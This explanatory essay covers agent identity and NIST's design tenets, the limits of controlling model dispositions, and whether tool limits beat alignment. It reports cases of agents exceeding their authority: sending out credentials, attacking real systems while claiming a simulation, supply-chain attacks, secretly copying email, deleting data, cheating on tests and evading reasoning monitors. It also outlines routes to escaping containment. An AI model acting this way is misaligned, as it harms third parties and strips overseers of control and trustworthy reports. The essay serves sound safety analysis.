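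Even a perfect login wouldn't show what the customer wanted. Dominic Forrest, of the identity company iProov, described an agent that shows a valid passkey (a cryptographic replacement for a password) although nobody has verified its specific intent. Matt Robb's keyboard sale went wrong in a similar way, because the messages came from his account with his permission but didn't reflect what he had meant to agree to.

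With a human helper, the law can resolve some of this afterwards, using long-standing rules on what a representative may agree to on someone's behalf. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* notes that those rules were developed with estate agents and other human representatives in mind. Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer, said at the same conference that protection against fraudulent online purchases by AI agents currently comes from credit card regulations. A customer whose agent pays another way may not have the same protection.

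The bank could refuse all agents until it can verify them, and SailPoint expects large companies to demand cryptographic proof of an outside agent's identity, owner and permitted access. Refusing all agents would be too strict if the bank offered no approved way to use one, because customers who wanted an agent would keep sharing their passwords. NIST similarly says that for consumers, the secure method also has to be the easy one. A separate login that can pay existing payees up to a monthly limit would give the agent less access than the customer has and about as much as the helper has.

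### A contractor with a deceptive script

In 24 of 25 runs, a script led Anthropic's coding agent to send out an employee's cloud credentials. Anthropic said a human contractor would also have followed the script. If so, it might seem unfair to give the agent less access than the contractor.

If contractors would also send out the credentials, the company shouldn't leave them where a contractor can send them. Parity requires only that contractors and the AI system get the same access, so it can be satisfied whether or not that access is enough to cause the loss.

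Suppose contractors are much more suspicious, and half of them refuse. An outsider who sends the script to ten contractors still has a 99.9% chance that at least one will run it (1 − 0.5¹⁰). If he needs to steal a secret only once, these contractors are barely safer than an agent that almost always runs the script. Human suspicion helps mainly if the first contractor to refuse warns the others. An agent that refuses and moves on to the next task doesn't protect other agents, but a firm could have software report the refused request and block its destination for everyone.

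### Identity and delegation

Many of these limits depend on telling an agent apart from the person it works for. If the assistant logs in as the owner, the bank can't give it fewer rights than he has. The bank's records will also show that he prepared every payment, and he may later be unable to prove that he didn't prepare a particular one. Security engineers want non-repudiation, meaning records that prevent someone from credibly denying what he did. NIST points out that shared credentials undermine this, as do agents running under a user's account on his own computer.

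If the owner asks the assistant to pay the paper supplier, the assistant may delegate reading the invoice to a sub-agent. A well-designed token for the sub-agent would be narrow and short-lived, and it would name the owner, the assistant and the sub-agent so that an investigator could trace the access back to the owner's instruction.

Many tokens in use today are "bearer" tokens, which anyone who gets hold of them can use, much as anyone can spend a banknote. NIST recommends methods that also require the sender to prove possession of a secret key tied to the token, so that a stolen token is useless on its own. This would not have helped at PocketOS if Crane had stored the key in the same file as the token.

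### NIST's ten tenets

In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) was still asking how AI agents differ from other software agents, what information should identify them, and which existing standards would need to change (*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, 2026). It received more than 600 responses, which NIST drew on for the ten design principles it published on 27 October in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

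According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles treat each agent as an accountable identity, separate from the people and systems it works for. Each agent should be traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. The principles also call for human involvement when the stakes rise, and for a tamper-evident record of the agent's actions that the agent can't alter.

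Most of this would also suit a bookkeeper. The biggest difference is the requirement to separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. An owner often combines the two for a bookkeeper by telling her to use her judgment about which refunds to approve. For an agent, software outside the model should enforce the rules, however persuasive the agent's reasons for an exception. NIST says that "guardrails alone are insufficient", which is consistent with the many cases where a model acted against correct instructions.

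Under the tenets, access decisions should also be deterministic, meaning that the same request under the same conditions always gets the same answer. A payment limit in the bank's software meets this requirement, but Claude Code's auto mode probably doesn't by itself, because it relies on a second model's judgment. Auto mode could still be useful as an additional check on requests that the fixed rules allow.

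According to Biometric Update's summary, stopping a confused deputy takes a combination of tenets: delegation, least privilege, separation of policy from the agent, and deterministic decisions. Suppose a forged invoice contains an instruction for the accounts assistant to pay a new account. The delegation record shows that the owner asked the assistant to pay the paper supplier. Least privilege prevents the assistant from changing the supplier's bank details. A separate policy allows payments only to accounts in the supplier records, and the payment software applies it every time. Without that policy, a properly identified assistant with a valid token could still prepare the payment to the fraudster.

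NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet, and its August post indicates some of the gaps. Work on giving a consumer's agent its own credential, tied to the consumer's identity, is at an early stage. Engineers are still developing ways to pass permissions along a chain of agents while narrowing them at each step. They haven't settled on a standard way to deploy agents, although where an agent runs affects how others can identify it. There may be no standard for how often software should ask people to approve something, or for what it may ask them to reveal. Ryan Galluzzo, who helped write the tenets, said at the conference where Rinearson spoke that standards are normally "in a much more mature place" when NIST begins such a project.

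The NCCoE plans to demonstrate systems that follow the tenets and to publish a guide with worked examples. NIST says organisations can already issue short-lived tokens with narrow permissions, using established standards such as OAuth 2.0, which lets a person give an application limited access to an account without sharing the password. The owner of the small firm can start by giving the assistant a separate bank login. Many banks offer such logins only for staff, so he should check that the terms allow an agent to use one. Even if they do, the bank's records may still list the assistant as an employee.

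## What it means to control an AI system's beliefs, and how well it works

NIST's tenets call for software outside the model to enforce an agent's limits. Developers also try to shape the model itself so that it won't attempt forbidden actions. People often describe this as controlling an AI system's beliefs. They may mean what it writes, how it represents its situation internally, or what it tends to do, and a developer can change one of these without changing the others.

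### Statements, representations and dispositions

Suppose the owner of the small firm asks the accounts assistant whether it may pay an account whose number has just arrived by email. The assistant replies that it may pay only accounts in the supplier records. This reply is a stated belief, which is text that the model produces about a rule, a fact or itself.

While the model processes an email, it computes many numbers, called activations. Patterns in these numbers can represent features of the situation, such as whether the email looks forged or whether the bank's system is only a test copy. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the patterns mean, but their methods often give only weak evidence.

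The owner can get a statement by asking for one, but to learn about the assistant's disposition, he has to watch how it handles such emails in many situations.

An AI system's actions can conflict with what it says. In September 2026, Anthropic noted that Claude Fable 5 had described price-fixing as unethical, then engaged in it during a business evaluation and rationalised doing so. The coding agent at PocketOS could likewise list the rules it had broken. Asking the accounts assistant to recite the payment rules therefore doesn't show the owner whether it will follow them.

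An agent can also do harm because it is wrong about its situation. An internal research model, one of the models behind the breaches that Anthropic disclosed in July, was wrongly told in its instructions that it had no internet access. It spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that it was a replica of the entire internet. It broke into outsiders' accounts, then recognised its mistake and stopped. The correct belief seems to have ended the attack, but this may have been luck, because when Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack.

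Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company during an exercise. The model correctly believed that the company was real, but it hardly ever questioned whether it had permission to attack. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the company's systems and the fictional target had the same name. The model downloaded users' data in bulk and deleted records.

### Did Mythos 5 believe it was in a simulation?

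The hardest case to interpret is Claude Mythos 5's malicious software package, which ran on 15 outside systems. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. In July Anthropic largely accepted this and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September it withdrew that judgment and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what it said.

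Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from several points in the transcript after editing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the environment was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed the results of individual tool calls to fresh copies of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies were much more likely to interpret these results as coming from a real system. When Anthropic questioned the model afterwards, it admitted possible harm more readily if told that no outside observer would see its answers.

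This doesn't prove that the model secretly knew the truth. The fresh copies presumably hadn't seen the false statement that there was no internet access, so they had less reason to expect a simulation. Interpretability methods found only weak signs that the model's statements were more confident than its internal state. The edited reruns are more informative, because they suggest that the attack depended little on what the model believed about its surroundings. Anthropic calls this pattern "biased reasoning", meaning that a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions.

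In a July cyber test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), with internet access deliberately enabled and the usual safeguards off, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI found such actions in 10 of 122 runs overall, so the other models took them in only 1 of 79. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and pressured its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

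AISI then rebuilt the situation in a simulation. It gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of the model's work so far, and either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers also edited the summary to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but this did not lower the attack rate, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

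The model's incorrect arguments all favoured the conclusion that its targets were simulated. If it had simply been confused, we would also expect some incorrect arguments that they were real. Järviniemi and colleagues saw similar problems in models from other companies, though less often.

A model's stated beliefs can mislead its overseers too. Anthropic tested new monitoring software that reads models' reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. The software would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. OpenAI found that models of the GPT-6 Astra class could evade such monitors, though mainly in tests that instructed them to do so.

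### What each means of control changes

Developers can train a model on written principles or reward it for good results. A firm that uses the model can give it standing instructions, known as a system prompt, and correct what it has been told about its situation.

| Means | Statements | Internal representation | Disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on written principles | Changes them | Probably changes it, but this is hard to check | Changes it, at least in situations like those in training |
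| Reinforcement learning | May change them as a side effect | May change it as a side effect | Changes it towards whatever earns a reward |
| System prompt | Usually changes them | Changes it while the text remains in the session | Leaves it alone, but gives it a different situation to respond to |
| Correcting the facts | Often changes them | May change it, unless the model explains the correction away | Leaves it alone |

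In the clearest experiment on written principles, OpenAI worked with the research firm Apollo Research to train two models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about a document of principles against "scheming" before they acted. Scheming means pretending to follow the developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. As a proxy for it, the researchers counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to its task. According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, though some serious failures remained.

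The training changes the model's disposition through the text, since the model learns both to cite the principles and to follow them. A developer may therefore find it hard to tell whether the model has learned to behave well or only to look as if it does. Futurism's *Coming Out of Alignment* quotes OpenAI's warning that trying to train out scheming can end up "simply teaching the model to scheme more carefully and covertly".

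In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a scorer grades the results, and training makes whatever led to high scores more likely. This method acts on behaviour directly, so it can change a disposition even when no one has written down a rule. But it strengthens whatever the scorer rewards, even if the developer didn't intend it, which is how OpenAI's models learned to cheat before the July intrusion. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* warns that persistence is valuable but can amplify misalignment. If a developer rewarded the accounts assistant only for the number of invoices paid, the assistant might learn to look for the owner's login whenever a payment got stuck. Cheating is widespread, at least in tests. In July, UK AISI reported finding some in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

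A system prompt affects the model only while the software keeps sending it, because it doesn't change the model's parameters. When the software running Summer Yue's agent compressed the session, the agent lost its instruction to ask before acting. Even a clear instruction that stays in place may not control a model that tends to find exceptions to it.

Giving a model the correct facts changes its behaviour only if it is disposed to act on them. When Anthropic added clues to Opus 4.7's transcript that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, but Mythos 5 mostly carried on after similar corrections about whether its target was real. The owner of the small firm could tell the accounts assistant that an email is a forgery, but this wouldn't stop the payment if the assistant had learned to pay whatever it could rather than only genuine invoices.

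### Evidence that training helps

Newer models often do better than their predecessors in developers' tests, including tests of resistance to injected instructions. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, where the only solution lay outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also restarted models from one point in the AISI transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these reruns, compared with 0–13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

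These comparisons make the newer models look somewhat better than they should, because Mythos 5 was an outlier even among Anthropic's own models. They also can't show what caused the difference, since the models differ in many ways. Anthropic has better evidence from a training experiment, in which adding more exercises designed to teach good conduct reduced biased reasoning on a test kept out of the training. It found no single cause of the bias in Mythos 5. The bias appeared during reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training went on, so the training tasks probably weren't rewarding it directly.

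OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. In a simulation of 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. In one case, Astra used a service's credential to read Slack messages. In another, it enabled every available action, turned off the approval of individual actions, and then set up an automatic task. However, Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, so a firm mainly worried about an AI finding its passwords would not clearly be safer with Astra.

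### Astra's simulated attacks

AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra on a different kind of task and got the opposite ranking. It gave each model a simulated security exercise with a limited scope and looked for supply-chain attacks, which harm the users of software by tampering with the software itself. In this exercise, such an attack meant attacking software that was not part of the test.

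GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, software meant to block such activity. The attacks included deceiving simulated developers, but they reached no live systems.

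AISI then tightened the instructions, so that they explicitly limited the exercise to a list of local targets. Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on a simulated internet target. It often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgment. Sometimes it treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Neither of the older models asked for permission. A developer who measured only how often a model asks before acting would have ranked Astra the safest of the three.

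The results from OpenAI and AISI are compatible, because a model can behave better on average and still behave worse when it is stuck. OpenAI's simulation covered a broad range of tasks, while AISI placed the models in a situation that resembled earlier incidents. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* explains that Astra began with a summary of previous failed attempts, so the permitted routes already looked unpromising. More capable models may also complete attacks that weaker ones would abandon, in which case part of the increase would reflect skill rather than willingness.

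On 28 September, the day AISI published these results, news outlets reported that OpenAI was shelving the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) relays that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico links the decision to a concern that existing safeguards might not be enough for future models.

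The decision counts in favour of testing dispositions, because the tests found a problem before customers had the model and OpenAI acted on the results. But it also suggests that the improvement OpenAI measured between Sol and Astra did not carry over reliably to the next version.

### The email scripts

Training meant to fix one weakness may create another. In September OpenAI began publishing reports on misbehaviour by its models. It started with six incidents, which Forlini (2026) described in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* as the first under a new disclosure framework. A report of 18 November is about an internal research model that was writing a document on health and fitness priorities during a training run on 17 October.

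In *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie*, Cornelißen (2026) describes an agent that, after context compaction, began looking for a script about vehicle expenses that nobody had mentioned. The compressed summary of the session was accurate and still described the fitness document. When the agent couldn't find the script, it assumed that a colleague had set up the environment again. It then wrote scripts that would secretly copy outgoing email to an additional address, and in its reasoning, it referred to the recipient as "attacker".

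The agent looked up its original task and noted that the task had nothing to do with email, but it dismissed the mismatch as a quirk of the test environment. In its final message, it said that a summary email would now also go to a personal mailbox. It never delivered the fitness document. No email went out, because the agent never ran the scripts. OpenAI's automatic monitoring caught the case, and OpenAI found eight similar cases in the same training run.

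Here the model had the correct facts in front of it, and no outsider had planted an instruction. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI wrote that the behaviour "might be rooted in interventions involved in training models to resist prompt injections", but said it was not certain. Such training has to show a model many malicious instructions, and the model may learn to reproduce them as well as resist them. OpenAI removed one such set of training data, but that data cannot be the whole explanation, because models trained without it behaved similarly. OpenAI also reported that Anthropic had seen Claude Opus 5.5 generate injected instructions by itself, though OpenAI found no proof of a common cause.

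The case did no harm, and nine cases in one training run of an unreleased model are weak evidence of how often a customer's agent would do this. It is still a reason not to judge a change in training only by how well it fixes the intended weakness. A test of resistance to malicious emails would not have checked whether the agent came up with malicious instructions itself.

### Why tests of dispositions are hard to trust

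Some misbehaviour is so rare that an ordinary test is likely to miss it. If each of Astra's 34 serious flags came from a separate task, its rate would be about one in 1,600 tasks, and a test of 500 similar tasks would have a 73% chance of finding nothing. If Sol did the same number of tasks, its rate would be about one in 740, and the same test would still find nothing about half the time. A developer could easily conclude that both models were safe, or that Sol was safer than Astra.

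Running more tests helps only if they include the situation that causes the misbehaviour. Anthropic admits that its audits before release did not lead it to expect misbehaviour as serious as Mythos 5's. It had never run a cyber exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world and had no solution within its scope. Even a million exercises that could be solved within their scope might not have revealed what the model would do when that was impossible. Anthropic has since added such an exercise, but it expects that other gaps remain.

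OpenAI had a similar experience with a model designed to work for long periods. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use revealed new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and added monitoring of whole sessions before restoring limited access. Anthropic reviewed Claude Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting staff use it more widely as an agent. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most concerning behaviour still appeared only later, in monitored use. A 24-hour review leaves little time to reproduce sessions that may last many hours.

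Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Suppose a model recognises 80% of its tests and behaves perfectly in them, but misbehaves in 10% of the rest. Its measured failure rate is 0.2 × 10%, or 2%. If the next version recognises 95% of the tests, the measured rate falls to 0.5%, even though the model would misbehave just as often in real work that it recognised as real. OpenAI acknowledges that test recognition could have affected its results on scheming. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they were aware of the evaluation.

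In other tests, a model that notices a simulation may behave worse, since it may conclude that nobody can get hurt. In Anthropic's version of the Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. Their rate of harmful action, about 30%, may therefore overstate how often they would act this way against a real target. AISI says the same problem is the main limitation of its Astra results, although it thinks the model might attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

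Developers can't correct a test result for a model's awareness of being tested unless they know which way that awareness pushes the model's behavior. They also can't rely on the model's reasoning to find out, because Mythos 5 wrote that its environment was simulated when it was not. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), as changed on 9 September, cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

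Dismissing every bad result from a simulation for the same reason would be a mistake. Anthropic treats misbehaviour in another set of simulated agent experiments as an early warning sign that developers should study before giving agents more authority. Järviniemi and colleagues go further, recommending that evaluators count such misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. In July, Mythos 5's reasoning also mentioned a simulation while it was targeting real people.

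## Whether limiting tools matters more than controlling beliefs

If tests of dispositions miss so much, the owner of the small firm might stop worrying about what his accounts assistant tends to do and think only about what it can reach. *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*, in The Indian Express, describes how the incidents of 2026 revived an old disagreement between researchers who try to give AI systems the right aims and those who rely on outside controls. The second group's view often takes the form of a principle, that limiting tools matters more than controlling beliefs. A model's stated beliefs are a poor guide to its actions, so the principle makes most sense as a comparison between limits and dispositions. It can still mean three different things:

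- Dispositions do not matter. With the right limits in place, it makes no difference what the model tends to do.
- Limits should never depend on dispositions. Whoever designs a limit should assume that the model may try to get past it, however well it has behaved so far.
- The next unit of effort is better spent on limits. An hour spent narrowing access prevents more harm than an hour spent improving or testing the model's conduct.

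The blog post *AI Safety Is a Category Error* comes close to claiming that dispositions don't matter. It imagines a system whose only possible outputs are "HotDog" and "Not HotDog", and argues that what the model inside is "thinking" makes no difference, however intelligent it is, because the engineer has left it nothing else to do. Hospitality Net's *AI Safety is About Smaller Permissions, Not Smarter Models*, an opinion piece by an employee of a hotel-technology company, defends the rule about designing limits. It argues that telling an agent not to delete data is a far weaker safeguard than never giving it permission to delete. The claim about effort is more modest, because it can be true even if dispositions matter a great deal. It can also hold for a firm that uses a model but not for the company that trains it.

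### Where the distinction comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew the underlying distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more intelligent than people. "Capability control" limits what a machine can do, and "motivation selection" shapes its goals. Capability control includes confining the machine, keeping it weak, and installing tripwires that shut it down when it attempts something dangerous. A sandbox and a read-only database account are both forms of capability control, although the account doesn't reduce the model's skill with databases. Bostrom considered capability control a temporary aid at best. He argued that people would eventually have to get such a machine's motives right unless they meant to confine it forever.

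Ten years later, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) wrote about systems already in use. In *AI safety is not a model property*, they argued that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing how and where people use it. A phishing email that asks someone to open an attachment before a deadline reads like any other office email. The harm is in the attachment, which the model has no access to. A model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write any emails. They therefore recommend stopping such attacks where they arrive, with email scanners and lists of dangerous websites.

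Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about misuse. They thought the argument applied less strongly to accidents, reward hacking and prompt injection, which are most of what the owner of an agent has to worry about. An agent inside a firm also often has the context that the email-writing model lacks. The coding agent at PocketOS had instructions against destructive commands and deleted the database anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor didn't say that training models to behave well was useless, and they allowed exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which a model should refuse to produce in any context. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts some of their points but objects to a blanket rule. It recommends deciding case by case whether to intervene in the model, the system around it or the place where people use it.

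Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed their position in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They described alignment and human approval of every action as opposite extremes, since the first leaves safety decisions to the AI and the second has a person second-guess all of them. They preferred methods in between, such as least privilege, audits, and circuit breakers that automatically stop operations at a safety threshold.

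In response to the incidents of 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that additional investment in controlling agents is likely to achieve more than additional investment in alignment. They also concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking.

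The argument for limiting tools rests on four premises, each of which needs some qualification: serious harm happens through tools, people can limit the effects of tools from outside the model, nobody can verify a model's dispositions well enough, and an enforced limit holds whatever causes the model to try to exceed it.

### Harm without a tool call

A model without tools can only produce text, and most of the losses in 2026 could not have happened without a tool call. If the agent at PocketOS had not been able to send commands, it could have suggested deleting the storage volume, but a person would have had to agree and delete it.

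People sometimes do agree, as in Meta's SEV1 incident, when an employee carried out the agent's bad advice. A persuasive system could also get people to do things they had not been considering. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. A system that asks for donations needs no access to anyone's bank account, because the donors make the payments themselves.

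In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor suggested that superhuman persuasion might turn out to be an unfounded concern, though they were unsure how much to allow for ordinary human limits such as running out of patience. The new result makes the concern harder to dismiss. But a donor may be glad to have given to charity, whereas persuading a finance director to send money to a stranger, or an engineer to open a sandbox, would require overcoming the person's interests and training. Success with donors is only weak evidence that a system could do that.

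A defender of limits can reply that people's access needs limits too. If the firm's bank required a partner's approval for payments above £5,000, a persuasive assistant would have to fool two people. This protects money, records and passwords, because an organisation decides what its staff may do with them. It doesn't help someone who takes bad advice about a medicine or an election, because no administrator has to approve that person's decision. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded overreliance on legal and medical advice from their 2024 argument. They accepted that studying the models makes sense for such overreliance, and cited an investigation in which most models often answered questions about an election incorrectly.

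Even an honest model can't prevent all harm of this kind, because it would still accurately summarise real news stories for someone who planned to add a misleading context. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading social media posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did. Honesty training and sandboxing would do little to stop such posts, so the defence has to come from platforms or readers. The premise that AI systems cause harm through their tools is therefore a good approximation when estimating what a firm can lose through its own agent, but it doesn't account well for how AI systems can affect public opinion.

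### How tightly a limit can bind

If the accounts assistant may release £5,000 a month and do nothing else, its owner knows the most it can directly cost him. He couldn't give a figure for an agent that maintains the firm's servers, because its limits must be wide enough to let it change almost anything on them. Hospitality Net's article acknowledges that AI systems become much more useful when connected to live data and real workflows, and recommends narrow credentials, separate environments, ways to undo changes and human approval for sensitive connections. These measures would reduce the possible loss, but the firm might still lose most of its data through a server agent.

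Any figure based on permissions also assumes that the agent has only the access someone gave it, which was false in the July intrusion. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* reports that researchers later found about 18,000 messages on an obscure German wiki page, where OpenAI's agents had started another message board in May. A blast radius calculated from those agents' permissions would have included neither the wiki nor Hugging Face.

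Kapoor and Narayanan respond that known control methods would have prevented the intrusion into Hugging Face. They are probably right, but OpenAI had not set limits that would have stopped the agents. If a trained model's lapses count against training as a safeguard, then mistakes in configuring limits should count against limits. Kapoor and Narayanan largely accept this. They want research into better methods, as well as investment in turning known techniques into usable tools and in changing organisations so that companies adopt them. They would also make AI companies liable for what their agents do, which would give those companies a reason to check their settings.

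### Testing a model and testing a barrier

Whether anyone can verify a disposition well enough depends on how much damage the system could do. Suppose the owner accepts an expected loss of £20 a month on 500 payments, or 4p per payment. If a single failure could cost him £200,000, the assistant may fail at most once in five million payments, and he would need about 15 million test payments without a failure to be 95% confident of that. If no payment can exceed £100, one failure in 2,500 is acceptable, and about 7,500 test payments without a failure would be enough. Even these numbers are optimistic, because models can behave differently in tests. Still, a tight limit can make it practical to test a disposition that would be hopeless to test in a system with wide access.

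Containment software fails too. Anthropic's proxy let out users' files, and OpenAI's network limits failed more than once. An agent looking for a way out may need only one flaw, and testing can't prove that such software has none, any more than it can prove that a model will always behave.

Barriers are still easier to inspect and repair. An engineer can read the rule that determines which accounts may receive money, find the mistake, and check that the corrected software blocks the payment every time. Nobody can yet read a model's disposition from its parameters in this way. Retraining a model can also have side effects, as OpenAI suspects happened with the email scripts.

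A firm can also combine barriers so that a single failure isn't enough to cause a loss. Kapoor and Narayanan made a related argument in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, in May 2026. They called government efforts to stop powerful AI from spreading brittle because these efforts rely on a single chokepoint, and recommended distributing defences across society. OpenAI's internal package service was such a chokepoint, because agents that got control of it no longer faced the limits it was supposed to enforce.

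When AI systems help build or check barriers, those barriers depend on the systems' dispositions more than they seem to. Sabin (2026), in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem*, reports that the researchers from METR and Redwood had six days to examine over 70,000 messages and files and 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning, and had to rely heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the attack. Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the researchers, said they didn't believe this agent had deceived them, but they had no way to confirm it. If a developer repairs its sandbox based on such an investigation, the repaired sandbox relies partly on the honesty of the kind of system it has to contain.

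### What a limit leaves undecided

People can rely on an enforced limit without knowing why a model might try to cross it. Anthropic points out that if credentials never enter a sandbox, they can't be extracted from it, whether by a user, an attacker or a model that has found a "creative" path. A working network block would have kept Claude Mythos 5's malicious package off other people's computers, whether or not the model believed it was in a simulation.

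Within the limit, however, what happens depends on the model's disposition and skill. Suppose the firm's supplier records include both Hartley Paper and Hartley Packaging, and the assistant pays one for the other's invoice. Both accounts are in the records and the amount is below the cap, so the payment software would allow the payment. An assistant that kept making this mistake could misdirect £60,000 in a year without exceeding its cap of £5,000 a month.

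The owner can add a rule that the recipient must match the supplier named in the order, and further rules for other mistakes. But if rules could settle every case, he could use ordinary accounting software instead of a language model. He uses the assistant for invoices that rules don't settle, such as one for a delivery that arrived with three boxes missing. He depends on its judgment for those, and tighter permissions can only limit the damage from its errors.

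Better judgment may even require more access. The assistant might need to read years of correspondence to tell whether a supplier's change of bank details is genuine. Narayanan and Kapoor make this argument about misuse in a 2025 essay. A model with extensive access to a user's personal information could better judge the user's intentions, but that access would violate least privilege and create new ways to steal the data.

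An agent that tends to stop when something is wrong can also fail to do so if the surrounding software gives it no working way to stop. Hindustan Times describes a fourth incident in Anthropic's evaluations, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered a third party's system and read a user's personal information after its attempts to abort had failed.

The hot dog system avoids these difficulties because neither answer can hurt anyone. The blog post notes that the risk depends on the application. A payment assistant whose only outputs were "pay" and "don't pay" would be just as restricted, yet it could still send thousands of pounds to the wrong company. A model's dispositions stop mattering only when every action it is permitted to take is acceptable.

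### When the system is more capable than its guards

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, asked at a summit in November 2026 how people could "retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves". People design barriers against the attacks they can think of, and a more capable system can find more. Anyone who agrees with Russell that containment therefore weakens as AI improves will conclude, as Bostrom did, that safety must eventually depend mostly on the AI's dispositions.

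Cotra told Sabin that focusing solely on securing test environments is a "losing battle". Agents will be much more capable in six months, she said, and if they have the same motivations, they will try their hardest to find holes. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* describes how a system more intelligent than any human security expert might get out of a well-protected environment. It could find a flaw that everyone had missed, persuade people to let it out, or pretend to be aligned until they released it. Better sandboxing would help only against the first of these. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also disputes the view that control without alignment is sufficient, which it attributes to Narayanan and Kapoor. Their 2026 essay is more cautious, since it calls control an unsolved problem.

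Russell has also helped to show how a disposition could succeed where a barrier fails. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell modelled a machine that is unsure how much a person would value its next action. Suppose the accounts assistant thinks a payment has a 90% chance of being worth £100 to the owner and a 10% chance of costing him £500. It has three options:

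- Make the payment, which is worth 0.9 × £100 − 0.1 × £500, or £40 on average.
- Switch itself off, which is worth nothing.
- Let the owner decide. If he always decides correctly, he allows the good payment and stops the bad one, which is worth 0.9 × £100, or £90 on average.

An assistant that cared only about the owner's benefit would therefore let him use the off switch, even if no barrier protected it. Letting him use it has no advantage if the assistant is certain about the payment, and less advantage if he often decides wrongly. The model also applies only if someone can build a machine that cares about the owner's benefit.

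Developers may not yet be able to rely on a model's disposition instead of barriers. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argues that current training produces models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. Christiano, who co-invented training models on human feedback and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, says that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and that none of the proposed fixes is reliable yet. If he is right, barriers may weaken before developers have a dependable disposition to replace them. He thinks AI companies should probably slow down now.

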